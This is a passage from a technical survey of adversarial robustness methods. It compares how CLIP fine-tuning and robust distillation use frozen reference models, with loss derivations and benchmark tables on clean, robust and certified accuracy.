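AGFT (alignment-guided fine-tuning) keeps the form of TeCoA's loss but replaces the label with the frozen CLIP's probabilities for the clean image:

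$$L_{\mathrm{AGFT}}(x) = \max_{x'}\; -\sum_k q_k(x)\,\log p_k(x')$$

This is the second term of TgRA applied to CLIP's zero-shot classifier, apart from a constant. Unlike a label, this soft target records that a picture of a beagle is closer to other dog breeds than to a teapot.

Cui and colleagues also argue that CLIP's probabilities combine the relative similarities of an image to the texts with the confidence of the original model, and that a robust model should copy only the similarities. They therefore compute the fine-tuned model's probabilities at temperature τ = 1/180 and the target at a higher temperature, τ/γ with γ = 0.4. CLIP's own temperature is 1/100.

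If the fine-tuned model reproduces the target exactly, the softmax formula implies that every gap between two similarities is γ times the original gap. The measurements fit this well. The gap between the best-matching text and the average text is 0.075 in the original CLIP and 0.029 after AGFT, a ratio of 0.39. Average confidence drops from 63.5% to 23.7%, compared with 54.2% for TeCoA. Cui's group take the lower confidence of robust models as evidence that calibration is needed, but most of AGFT's own drop comes from the target they chose. Shrinking all the gaps by the same factor doesn't change which text matches best, so it needn't reduce accuracy.

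The soft targets matter more than the temperatures. These are averages over 15 datasets after training on ImageNet, with 20-step PGD at 1/255 as the attack:

| Target | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Label (TeCoA) | 56.93% | 38.51% |
| Reference's probabilities, CLIP's own temperature | 60.97% | 45.07% |
| Reference's probabilities, γ = 0.4 and τ = 1/180 | 61.35% | 46.57% |

Replacing the label accounts for 4.0 of the 4.4 points gained in clean accuracy and 6.6 of the 8.1 points gained in robust accuracy. The remaining gains may be slightly overstated, since Cui and colleagues report their grid of temperatures on the same 15 test datasets. Too soft a target reduces robust accuracy, which fell to 33.3% with γ = 0.2 at CLIP's own temperature. AutoAttack lowers the final model's robust accuracy to 42.8%, still well above TeCoA's 37.0%.

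AGFT also preserves more of the original ranking than TeCoA does. Cui's group compared each model's five most likely classes with the original CLIP's five for the clean image, dividing the number of shared classes by the number that appear in either list. On clean images, the average overlap was 62% for AGFT and 48% for TeCoA. On attacked images, it was 56% and 43%.

Prediction matching compares only probabilities, so the two models don't need to share an embedding space. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) trained one CLIP model to match a frozen CLIP with a different architecture on attacked images. The trained model's accuracy on clean images from other datasets fell sharply, so matching a CLIP model's predictions on one list of texts doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its general ability.

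### Which changes each penalty allows

*Lipsum-FT* (2024), a work on ordinary fine-tuning without attacks, argues that feature matching is too blunt because only some changes in an image's embedding affect its relation to texts. The Lipsum-FT method therefore penalises changes in the embedding's dot products with random texts and leaves it freer to move in other ways. The TRAG paper, by three of the researchers behind AGFT, gives this argument a mathematical form. (TRAG stands for textual response-aware guidance.)

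The drift Δ is the fine-tuned model's embedding of the attacked image minus the reference's embedding of the clean image, with both embeddings scaled to length one. Feature matching penalises the squared length of Δ, so drift of a given size receives the same penalty in every direction.

For prediction matching, drift changes the similarity to text *i* by *s<sub>i</sub>* · Δ, where *s<sub>i</sub>* is that text's embedding. Dividing by the temperature gives the change in the logit. For small changes, the KL divergence is half the variance of these logit changes, weighted by the reference's probabilities *q*. Written out over pairs of texts, it is

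$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) \approx \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\sum_{i<j} q_i q_j \big[(s_i - s_j)\cdot\Delta\big]^2$$

Each pair of texts adds a penalty on drift along the line between them. The penalty is weighted by the product of the two texts' probabilities under the reference model, so a pair adds little if either probability is low.

With two texts, only one pair remains, and the penalty is *q*(1 − *q*)[(*s*₁ − *s*₂) · Δ]²/2τ². Suppose the texts have the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the temperature is CLIP's 1/100. The table gives the penalties for three drifts of about the same length:

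| Drift | Feature matching | Prediction matching, *q* = 0.5 | Prediction matching, *q* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.005, −0.005, 0), towards one text and away from the other | 0.00005 | 0.125 | 0.005 |
| (0.005, 0.005, 0), towards both | 0.00005 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0.007), unrelated to either | 0.00005 | 0 | 0 |

The two methods' figures are on different scales, which the loss weights can offset, so the useful comparison is within each column. Feature matching penalises all three drifts equally. Prediction matching penalises only the drift that changes the balance between the texts, and the penalty is 25 times stronger when the reference splits its probability evenly between them than when it gives one of them 99%.

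The last row shows a risk for zero-shot use that matching predictions on the original pair can't prevent. If a test later includes a third text at (0, 0, 1), this drift raises the image's similarity to that text by 0.007, which doubles the text's odds against either of the other two.

A longer list of class names helps less when the reference is confident. ImageNet's 1,000 class names form almost half a million pairs, which point in many directions. But if the reference gives one class 99%, the weights of all the pairs add up to less than 0.01. If it divides its probability equally among ten classes, they add up to 0.45. This is another reason AGFT's softened targets might help, since they spread the penalty over more pairs.

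### A penalty derived from the text encoder

TRAG is designed to cover many directions while giving more weight to those that correspond to differences in meaning. It estimates these directions from the frozen text encoder, using each ImageNet class name as an "anchor". For each anchor, TRAG calculates how the text embedding would change if the vectors representing the name's words changed slightly. The embedding would move a lot in some directions and barely at all in others. TRAG uses the large movements as a proxy for differences in meaning that later texts might express.

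The next problem is how to divide a fixed total penalty among the directions. The criterion is the average, over possible changes to the text, of the worst error in similarity that drift could cause without exceeding a set penalty. For two independent directions, this comes to

$$\frac{k_1}{w_1} + \frac{k_2}{w_2}$$

where *k* is the average squared response in a direction and *w* is the weight of the penalty there. The best weights are proportional to the square root of *k*. If the squared responses are 9 and 1 and the total weight is 2, an equal split gives an error of 9 + 1 = 10. Weights in proportion to the squared responses, 1.8 and 0.2, also give 10. The square-root rule gives weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and an error of 8.

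This produces one matrix of weights per anchor. For each training image, TRAG averages the matrices, giving more weight to anchors that are similar to the clean image under the original CLIP. It then rescales the result, *M<sub>x</sub>*, so that its total weight equals that of feature matching. The full loss is TeCoA's label loss plus λΔᵀ*M<sub>x</sub>*Δ, with λ = 15. The matrices for all 1,000 anchors are computed once, before training, which takes about six minutes.

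The proof shows only that the weights are optimal for the assumed changes in the text. Whether random changes to word vectors resemble the differences among real class names is an empirical matter. The TRAG paper tests the penalty by replacing it with others in the same training procedure. The figures are averages over 16 datasets, with a budget of 2/255 and two of the attacks from AutoAttack:

| Penalty added to the label loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
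|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | 58.69% | 34.44% |
| Prediction matching | 54.81% | 34.91% |
| Both | 58.72% | 34.44% |
| TRAG, same matrix for every image | 58.92% | 34.66% |
| TRAG, matrices assigned to the wrong anchors | 58.83% | 34.76% |
| TRAG | 59.60% | 35.09% |

Feature matching beats prediction matching by 3.9 points in clean accuracy, the largest effect. Combining the two adds almost nothing to feature matching alone. TRAG beats feature matching by only 0.9 points on clean images and 0.7 under attack, and it still does slightly better when its matrices are assigned to the wrong anchors. The table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs, so differences this small are weak evidence that the details of the text encoder's responses matter.

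A second table shows what the models preserve, measured on 500 images from each of 15 datasets outside the training data. Every measure uses the original CLIP's output on the clean image as the reference. "Retention" is the share of the original model's correct answers that the fine-tuned model still gives under attack. The first four rows come from the comparison of penalties above, and the others are complete methods with their own training settings.

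| Model | Squared feature distance, clean | KL divergence, clean | KL divergence, attacked | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | 0.179 | 0.508 | 1.127 | 44.56% |
| Prediction matching | 0.326 | 0.632 | 1.073 | 45.49% |
| Both | 0.178 | 0.486 | 1.091 | 45.01% |
| TRAG | 0.242 | 0.453 | 0.995 | 46.26% |
| TeCoA | 0.444 | 0.866 | 1.503 | 34.50% |
| FARE | 0.161 | 0.433 | 1.187 | 39.70% |
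| AGFT | 0.599 | 1.167 | 1.500 | 44.97% |

TRAG's features move further from the original model's than the feature-matching model's do, but its predictions stay closer, as the analysis of directions would suggest. On clean images, however, FARE stays slightly closer than TRAG in both features and predictions, so TRAG's lead over FARE is limited to attacked images.

Neither distance measure can replace a test of accuracy. AGFT scores badly on both, worse even than TeCoA on clean images, but its retention is among the highest. Much of the discrepancy arises because AGFT deliberately shrinks the gaps between similarities, which lowers its confidence. KL divergence rises when confidence falls, even if the ranking of the classes stays the same.

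### Conflicting results

When Wang and colleagues developed PMG-AFT, they compared several versions of its penalty, and feature matching did badly:

| Quantity compared | Distance | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | KL divergence | 55.71% | 31.95% |
| Output probabilities | Squared-distance type (*L*₂) | 48.21% | 27.23% |
| Features | Squared-distance type (*L*₂) | 38.32% | 22.90% |
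| Features | Cosine | 52.98% | 24.53% |

TeCoA, which has no such penalty, had 46.99% clean and 26.96% robust accuracy, so matching features by *L*₂ distance lowered both.

The drop in clean accuracy to 38% looks more like a result of unstable training than of making the models agree in features. An unchanged CLIP would satisfy PMG-AFT's reference term perfectly, so an overly strong penalty should leave the model close to where it started, with clean accuracy near 60%. The cosine version, which ignores the vectors' lengths, did much less damage and even beat TeCoA on clean images.

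In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion with AdvFLYP, which trains on web image-text pairs using CLIP's original kind of loss. Adding prediction matching raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 from 34.94% to 37.40% and lowered clean accuracy from 54.27% to 53.86%. Feature matching left robust accuracy almost unchanged, at 35.01%, but raised clean accuracy to 57.50%. Using both gave 37.74% under attack and 55.84% on clean images.

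Xing's group attribute the difference from PMG-AFT to the training data. They argue that web images are noisy and that attacks on them distort the embeddings badly, so a penalty on features has more damage to prevent. In support, they added the same two penalties to TeCoA on labelled ImageNet images, where feature matching brought only about one point. The four comparisons line up as follows, with clean accuracy before robust accuracy:

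| Experiment | Training data | Image given to the reference | Feature matching | Prediction matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, best feature version | TinyImageNet, labelled | Attacked | 52.98% / 24.53% | 55.71% / 31.95% |
| Xing and colleagues, added to TeCoA | ImageNet, labelled | Attacked | 52.31% / 32.94% | 54.25% / 33.89% |
| Xing and colleagues, added to AdvFLYP | Web image-text pairs | Attacked | 57.50% / 35.01% | 53.86% / 37.40% |
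| TRAG paper | ImageNet, labelled | Clean | 58.69% / 34.44% | 54.81% / 34.91% |

The attacks and test datasets differ, so only comparisons within a row are fair. Prediction matching gives higher robust accuracy in every row, although the margin in the TRAG paper is only half a point. This is probably because an attacker has to change the balance between texts to change the predicted class, and prediction matching concentrates on that balance. The results for clean accuracy are less consistent, with each kind of matching scoring higher in two rows.

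The last row is evidence that noisy data isn't the whole explanation. The TRAG paper's comparison used labelled ImageNet images, and feature matching still preserved clean accuracy much better. FARE, also trained on ImageNet, had the best clean accuracy of all Xing's robust models, at 59.45% compared with 62.03% for the original CLIP. Noisy web data may increase the benefit of feature matching, but it isn't necessary for it.

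Whether the reference receives the clean or the attacked image may matter more than whether the models match features or predictions. On a sample of ImageNet pictures, Xing and colleagues found that an attack rotates the original CLIP's embedding by about 34 degrees. A reference given the attacked image therefore produces a badly displaced target, and feature matching penalises departures from that target in every direction. FARE and the TRAG paper's comparison avoid this by giving the reference the clean image. This would explain the three rows with labelled data, but not AdvFLYP, where feature matching helped clean accuracy even though the reference received the attacked image.

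Part of AdvFLYP's result may come from self-consistency instead. Each of its two penalties compares the fine-tuned model with the frozen model and also compares the fine-tuned model's own clean and attacked outputs. The main ablation switches both comparisons on or off together. In a smaller experiment with 100,000 pairs, Xing's group kept only the comparisons with the frozen model, and clean accuracy fell. The gain from "feature matching" in AdvFLYP therefore doesn't isolate the reference model's contribution.

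FARE and AGFT are simpler to compare, since both give the reference the clean image and neither uses labels. In the TRAG paper's tests at 2/255, FARE had 57.1% clean and 29.3% robust accuracy, and AGFT had 56.4% and 33.6%. Matching predictions instead of features lowered clean accuracy by less than a point and raised robust accuracy by more than four, though the methods also differ in their training schedules. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds a combined model from a FARE encoder, which draws on image features, and a TeCoA encoder, which draws on texts.

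The evidence favours feature matching, with a clean image as the reference's input, for a model that must handle unforeseen texts or pass its vectors to another network. It favours prediction matching for classification under attack. An experiment that tested both penalties with both kinds of reference input, on the same data and with a separately tuned weight for each, would show how much of the disagreement over clean accuracy comes from the reference's input image.

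## Does the reference itself have to be robust?

Most of the methods described so far use a non-robust reference to preserve clean accuracy. An older line of work uses a robust reference instead and tries to transfer its robustness to a smaller network, the student. The student usually has a different architecture, so it can't start from the reference's weights.

### Distillation from a robust reference

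Goldblum and colleagues began this work in 2020 with ARD (adversarially robust distillation), which trains a student to match a robust network's output even when the student's input is under attack. RSLAD (robust soft label adversarial distillation), which Zi and colleagues published in 2021, also uses the reference's output to generate the attacks:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x)\big) + \alpha \max_{x'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

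This loss is the same as TgRA's apart from the weights. TgRA produces a robust model from a non-robust reference, so the loss doesn't need a robust reference to work.

A robust reference can still help. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, reran several methods on CIFAR-10 with the same robust reference, which had 84.75% clean accuracy and 54.33% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The student was ResNet-18, a fairly small image network:

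| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no reference | 82.50% | 48.04% |
| TRADES, no reference | 82.78% | 47.63% |
| ARD | 83.29% | 50.01% |
| RSLAD | 82.98% | 51.49% |
| CGARD | 82.96% | 52.46% |

The reference adds two to four points of robustness but almost no clean accuracy. The same student reaches 95.28% clean accuracy with ordinary training, and this reference can't help it close that gap because the reference has itself lost much of that accuracy.

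CGARD, the method of Li and colleagues, uses two targets for the student's output on an attacked image. One is the reference's output on the same image. The other is the reference's output on a different image within the budget, chosen so that the reference is at least as confident in the correct class as it is on the clean image. Either target alone gives 51.8% under AutoAttack. This suggests that whether the reference receives the attacked image matters little when the reference is robust, though it may matter a good deal with the original CLIP.

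### When a more robust reference produces a weaker student

In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 using RSLAD and various robust references. The table shows four of these references, each named after its paper's first author. WRN stands for "wide residual network", and the two numbers give its depth and width.

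| Reference | Reference under AutoAttack | Student under AutoAttack | Student's drop from its best epoch, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen (WRN-34-10) | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 points |
| Rebuffi (WRN-70-16) | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 points |
| Gowal (WRN-28-10) | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 points |
| Bartoldson (WRN-94-16) | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 points |

The least robust reference produced the most robust student. The Gowal and Bartoldson students did worse than a student trained by TRADES without a reference, which had 46.46%. Zi and colleagues had already noticed that stronger references eventually stop helping. The usual explanation, that a small student can't match a much larger network, doesn't fit these results, because the smallest reference produced the worst student and the second largest produced a good one.

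The last column measures robust overfitting, which is when accuracy under attack on new images peaks during training and then falls, while accuracy under attack on the training images keeps rising.

### Images that a student can't learn robustly

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trace the overfitting to particular training images. They trained 60 models on CIFAR-10 for each of four architectures, using six training methods with ten random seeds each. They evaluated each model at its most robust epoch, before overfitting set in. A training image is "robustly unlearnable" for an architecture if all 60 of that architecture's models get it wrong.

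Of the 50,000 training images, 8,979 were unlearnable for MobileNet-V2, a small network, 5,217 for ResNet-18, and 1,559 for the larger WRN-34-10. Larger networks can learn most of these images, so the images are not simply corrupt or mislabelled. A large reference may be confident about an image for good reasons that the student cannot represent.

The paper models this situation with a two-class problem. Each input consists of several patches, one of which contains a signal while the others contain random noise unique to that input. In most inputs the signal lies along a direction **u** that the student can detect, but in a few it lies along a direction **v** that the student, by construction, cannot. Both references in the model are robust and confident about the **u** inputs. On the **v** inputs, one assigns each class a probability of 50%, while the other is confident and correct.

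Let *q* be the reference's probability for the correct class and *p* the student's probability for it on the attacked input. The derivative of the distillation loss with respect to the student's output in favour of the correct class is simply

$$p - q$$

For **u** inputs, the student learns the signal, *p* approaches *q* and the gradient shrinks. For **v** inputs, the student detects no signal, so *p* starts at about 0.5. If *q* is also 0.5, there is almost no gradient. If *q* is close to 1, the gradient is about −0.5, and training keeps pushing the student's output up. Only the noise patches in the input can raise it, so the student memorises them.

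This takes longer than learning the signal. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the two times are

$$T_{\text{signal}} \approx \frac{1}{\eta\,\sigma_0\, s^3} \qquad\qquad T_{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{N}{\eta\,\sigma_0\, r^3}$$

where η is the learning rate, σ₀ the scale of the initial weights, *s* the strength of the signal, *r* the typical length of a noise patch and *N* the number of training inputs. The factor *N* arises because the signal recurs throughout the training set, whereas each noise pattern occurs in only one input. The delay fits the usual course of robust overfitting, where accuracy on new images rises before it falls.

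Memorised noise also helps an attacker, who can add a little of the memorised pattern to a new input and outweigh the signal. Lee and Chung prove that the error under attack on new **u** inputs is then at least about 50%, even though the student has learned **u**. With the uncertain reference, the error approaches zero over a training period long enough for the student trained with the confident reference to memorise noise. Adversarial training without a reference fails in the same way as training with the confident reference, because a label is a target with *q* = 1.

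The proof concerns a two-layer network that is completely insensitive to **v**, a much simpler case than any real one, but it shows that the reference's robustness isn't what causes the harm. The reference in this loss receives only clean inputs, so only its confidence on them matters. A non-robust reference could presumably do the same harm. Short training may limit the problem in CLIP, since FARE trains for only two epochs on ImageNet, whereas the CGARD students train for 300.

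### Tests of the theory

The controlled experiment on CIFAR-10 varied the share of unlearnable images in the training set from 0% to 20%. As the share rose, ResNet-18 students overfitted more under ordinary adversarial training and with the confident Gowal reference. With the Chen reference, robustness on new images stayed stable even at 20%. Accuracy under attack on the training images levelled off below 100%, as one would expect if the student did not fit the unlearnable images.

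This suggests a way to choose a reference before training a student. Lee and Chung measure the entropy of the reference's predictions on unlearnable images under attack. Entropy is zero when a model puts all its probability on one class and about 2.3 when it gives ten classes equal probability. To avoid training 60 models, they approximate the unlearnable set with the images that a single adversarially trained network gets wrong. Among a collection of public robust models used as references, those with higher entropy on this set tended to have more robust students. The reference's accuracy under AutoAttack was negatively correlated with the student's robustness.

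They then compared a low-entropy reference with a high-entropy one across five distillation methods, including ARD and RSLAD. The averages were:

| Reference's entropy | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Drop from best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 84.33% | 42.46% | 40.68% | 7.23 points |
| 1.882 | 85.10% | 54.97% | 50.59% | 0.53 points |

Changing the reference made a difference of ten points under AutoAttack, while the best and worst of the five methods were about four to five and a half points apart when they used the same reference. Overfitting late in training explains only about half the gap under PGD. The two groups of students would still have been about six points apart at their best epochs.

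The high-entropy reference was trained with Chen and Lee's method, LTD, and LTD's softened targets probably explain its uncertainty. It also differs from the low-entropy reference in architecture and training, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

In the 2025 paper, Lee and Chung tested this more directly by mixing the true labels into the Rebuffi reference's outputs in increasing proportions, which makes the targets more confident without changing the reference. The students' "adversarial variance", meaning how much their predictions under attack depend on the particular sample of training data, rose steadily with the proportion of true labels. Students with higher variance also tended to overfit more.

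### Do attacks on the student also affect the reference?

The 2025 paper has a different explanation for the failures, based on whether attacks transfer from the student to the reference. Let *x′<sub>S</sub>* be an attack against the student and *x′<sub>R</sub>* an attack on the same image against the reference. The student's attack counts as transferable if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x'_S)\,\|\,q(x)\big) \ge D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x'_S)\,\|\,q(x'_R)\big)$$

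For 98% of training images, the Chen reference responded to the student's attack more as it would to an attack of its own than as it does to the clean image. The figure was 68% for Rebuffi, but only 20% for Bartoldson and 15% for Gowal. If the attack barely affects the reference's output, that output stays close to a one-hot label and gives the student little more information than the label would.

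To test whether such images cause overfitting, Lee and Chung trained students on the full dataset for 90 epochs, then continued on either only transferable or only non-transferable images. The students that continued on non-transferable images overfitted severely, while the others did not.

SAAD (sample-wise adaptive adversarial distillation) tries to correct for an unsuitable reference by weighting each image's loss by the entropy of the reference's output on the attacked image. With the Bartoldson reference, adding these weights to the distillation method raised the student's accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.94% to 50.34%. With a reference trained by LTD, the weights made almost no difference, raising accuracy from 52.55% to 52.69%. Choosing a suitable reference therefore still worked better than weighting the loss to correct for an unsuitable one.

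In the 2026 paper, Lee and Chung describe the lack of transferable attacks as a symptom and confident targets on unlearnable images as the cause. Overconfidence is harmful in both accounts, but on different images. When both networks classify an easy image confidently, the student's attack may not transfer, so SAAD gives the image a low weight. Under the newer theory, the image is harmless because the student can learn its signal. The experiment with different shares of unlearnable images favours the newer account. Softening a confident reference's targets on only the unlearnable images would be a sharper test.

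### Certified accuracy

Accuracy under attack shows only that particular attacks failed. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly, with a proof that no change within the budget can alter its answer. One way to prove this is to pass ranges of values through the network instead of single values. The image is certified if the correct class's lowest possible score is higher than every other class's highest possible score.

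These ranges are often too wide. For instance, if *a* lies between 0 and 1, then *a* − *a* is always 0, but a calculation that treats the two terms separately gives a range from −1 to 1. A network can therefore be robust on an image even if a verifier can't prove it. Certified training adjusts the network to keep the calculated ranges narrow, which usually lowers clean accuracy.

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, adds feature matching to certified training. The loss pulls the student's features, including the bounds on what they could become under attack, towards a frozen reference's features for the clean image. Single models trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255 gave these results:

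| Reference | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.51% | 63.50% |
| Standard network | 81.48% | 62.52% |
| Adversarially trained network | 81.55% | 64.60% |

Both references improved clean accuracy by about two points, but only the robust one improved certified accuracy. Over six runs, the robust reference raised average certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%, so that gain is reliable, though small. The standard reference lowered certified accuracy by one point, but that loss is less certain.

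This doesn't contradict TgRA's success with a non-robust reference, because TgRA's results measure accuracy under attack, which can be much higher than the share of images a verifier can certify. De Palma's robust reference had 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier could certify only 1.2% of the 500 images tested. Matching a standard network's features might make the student harder to verify without making it easier to attack. De Palma gives no AutoAttack figure for the student with the standard reference, so the results don't show whether this happened.

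A reference also needn't have the property it helps to produce. The robust reference helped the student gain certified accuracy despite having almost none itself. De Palma attributes this to the reference's better internal representation, which the student can imitate while certified training keeps the student verifiable.

### One clean and one robust reference

Some methods use a standard reference for clean images and a robust one for attacked images. B-MTARD (balanced multi-teacher adversarial robustness distillation), which Zhao, Wang and Wei published in 2024, has the loss

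$$L = w_1\,\mathrm{CE}\big(q_{\text{clean}}(x),\,p(x)\big) + w_2\,\mathrm{CE}\big(q_{\text{robust}}(x'),\,p(x')\big)$$

B-MTARD adjusts the two weights during training to balance how fast the student learns from each reference, according to *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026). The method also adjusts each reference's temperature to bring the entropy of its output closer to the student's. This softens the targets from a reference that is more confident than the student, which is roughly what the work on unlearnable images would support.

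Takahashi's group fix the weights at 0.1 for clean images and 0.9 for attacked ones and add feature matching at several layers. Their "double distillation" matches only the robust reference's features, while "joint distillation" matches those of both references. They build on IBD (information bottleneck distillation), which matches features in the same way but has only a robust reference. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the results were:

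| Method | References | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | Robust | 83.40% | 51.49% |
| IBD | Robust | 83.62% | 51.78% |
| B-MTARD | Clean and robust | 89.52% | 45.12% |
| Double distillation | Clean and robust | 84.08% | 51.69% |
| Joint distillation | Clean and robust | 84.02% | 51.89% |

B-MTARD gains about six points of clean accuracy over IBD but loses nearly seven under attack. Joint distillation gains 0.4 points of clean accuracy and 0.1 under attack, which may only be variation between training runs. When Takahashi and colleagues added B-MTARD's balancing rules to joint distillation, clean accuracy rose to 86.77% and accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 47.14%. The clean reference seems mostly to shift the student along the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

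A larger student may make better use of both references. With a student of 21 million parameters, joint distillation had 1.2 points more clean accuracy than IBD and only 0.2 points less accuracy under AutoAttack. With a student of 1 million, it had 0.7 points more clean accuracy than IBD and 0.7 points less under AutoAttack.

### The reference's mistakes set a ceiling

Without labels, the quality of the reference's answers becomes critical. Unsupervised domain adaptation is a clear example. It starts with labelled images of one kind, such as product photographs from Amazon, and aims to classify unlabelled images of another kind, such as webcam pictures of similar objects. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation*, first adapt a standard network to the new images and freeze it. Their method, DART (disentangled adversarial robustness training), then trains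 a robust copy on the unlabelled images:

$$L = w(x)\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x)\big)\Big] + \mathrm{MSE}\big(f(x),\,f_0(x)\big)$$

This combines TgRA's two comparisons with feature matching on clean images (MSE is the mean squared difference). The weight *w*(*x*) is 1 minus the entropy of the reference's output, scaled to run from 0 to 1. DART therefore gives less weight to images on which the reference is uncertain, while SAAD gives them more. They differ because SAAD's reference is usually right but may be too confident for the student, whereas DART's reference is more likely to be wrong when it is uncertain.

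If the robust model misclassifies an image, then either it disagrees with the reference or the reference is wrong too. Applying this to clean and attacked images gives the bound that Huang's group use:

$$\text{clean error} + \text{error under attack} \;\le\; d_{\text{clean}} + d_{\text{attack}} + 2\,e_{\text{ref}}$$

Here *d* is the share of images on which the model disagrees with the reference's clean answer, and *e*<sub>ref</sub> is the reference's error rate on clean images. Training can reduce only *d*. If the reference is wrong on 12% of clean images and the model always gives the reference's clean answer, the model is also wrong on 12%, with or without an attack. To do better, it would have to be right where the reference is wrong, and the loss doesn't reward that.

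On Office-31, a set of photos of office objects taken in three settings, the robust models' clean accuracy stayed just below this ceiling. Three adapted references averaged 88.2%, 88.9% and 89.7% clean accuracy, and the robust models trained from them averaged 88.0%, 88.5% and 89.0%. When Huang and colleagues replaced the reference with one trained on the true labels, the robust model's clean accuracy rose to 100%.

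With the first of those references, DART raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.5% to 84.9%. But Huang's group tested on the same unlabelled images they had used for training, so these figures don't show how robust the models are on new images. In Lee and Chung's experiments, the accuracy under attack of students of the low-entropy reference fell from about 96% on training images to 42% on new ones. DART was also much less robust on DomainNet, a larger collection with 345 classes, even when tested on its training images. In one DomainNet task, classifying photographs after learning from labelled paintings, it had 57.9% clean accuracy and 19.2% under AutoAttack.

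Training with labels can make a model more accurate than its reference, because the model can learn the correct answer from the labels when the reference is wrong. In Wang and colleagues' TinyImageNet experiments, CLIP trained with both a label term and a reference term was about five points more accurate on clean images than its reference.

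## How is the balance between clean accuracy and robustness set?

Most of the methods described so far give up some clean accuracy for robustness, and each has at least one setting that controls how much. Researchers disagree about whether this trade-off is unavoidable.

### Why there may be a trade-off

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which the two conflict. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, one reliable feature and many weak ones. The reliable feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of η times the label, where η is small. For example, with 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of any one of them matches the label only 51% of the time. But the mean of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label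 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that relies on the weak features.

An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, here 0.06, can make the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. A classifier that averages them is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The reliable feature hardly changes, so a classifier that uses it alone has 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

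No classifier can do well on both clean and attacked inputs. In 5% of clean inputs, the reliable feature is wrong and contradicts the weak ones. To reach 99% clean accuracy, a classifier must follow the weak features in at least four out of five of these cases. But an attack can create the same contradiction when the reliable feature is right, and following the weak features then gives the wrong answer. This classifier's accuracy under attack is therefore at most 19%. For a classifier with 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. More training data can't raise these limits, because they come from the distribution.

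*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the attack in this example doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. With the numbers above, an altered input does look far more like a typical member of the other class, so a classifier that changes its answer is arguably right.

Real images seem to leave more room between classes. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the largest pixel difference between each image and the most similar image from another class. The closest pair in the CIFAR-10 training set differed by about 54/255, nearly seven times the usual budget of 8/255. The smallest gap was three times the budget on SVHN and 36 times on a subset of ImageNet, after they excluded a few duplicate or very noisy images.

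If every two classes are at least 2*r* apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than *r* by choosing the class with the nearest possible member. Such a change always leaves an image closer to its own class than to any other. This argument doesn't apply to Tsipras's classes because they overlap.

The difficulty is that nobody has a list of every possible member of a class. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a perfectly accurate one is easy to learn, but an algorithm may not be able to learn the robust one from a realistic amount of data.

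Experiments by Yang and colleagues also suggest that learning is the obstacle, since the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness appeared on new images but not on those the network had trained on. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave 99.8% clean accuracy and 93.5% accuracy under attack on the training images, but only 83.5% and 43.5% on the test images.

### Pareto fronts

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The Pareto front of a group of models consists of those that no other model in the group dominates. Some of Yang's CIFAR-10 results, with 10-step PGD at about 8/255, illustrate this:

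| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96% | 43.66% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55% | 46.63% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% |
| TRADES, β = 3, with dropout | 86.43% | 49.01% |
| TRADES, β = 6, with dropout | 84.69% | 52.32% |

Among the first five models, the front consists of ordinary training and TRADES at β = 3 and β = 6. Raising β from 1 to 3 improved both clean accuracy and robustness, so the trade-off began only above β = 3. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, shifted the front. With dropout, TRADES at β = 3 dominates every robust model trained without it. A good control should let the user choose a point on the front, but changing the training method can help more than any choice of β.

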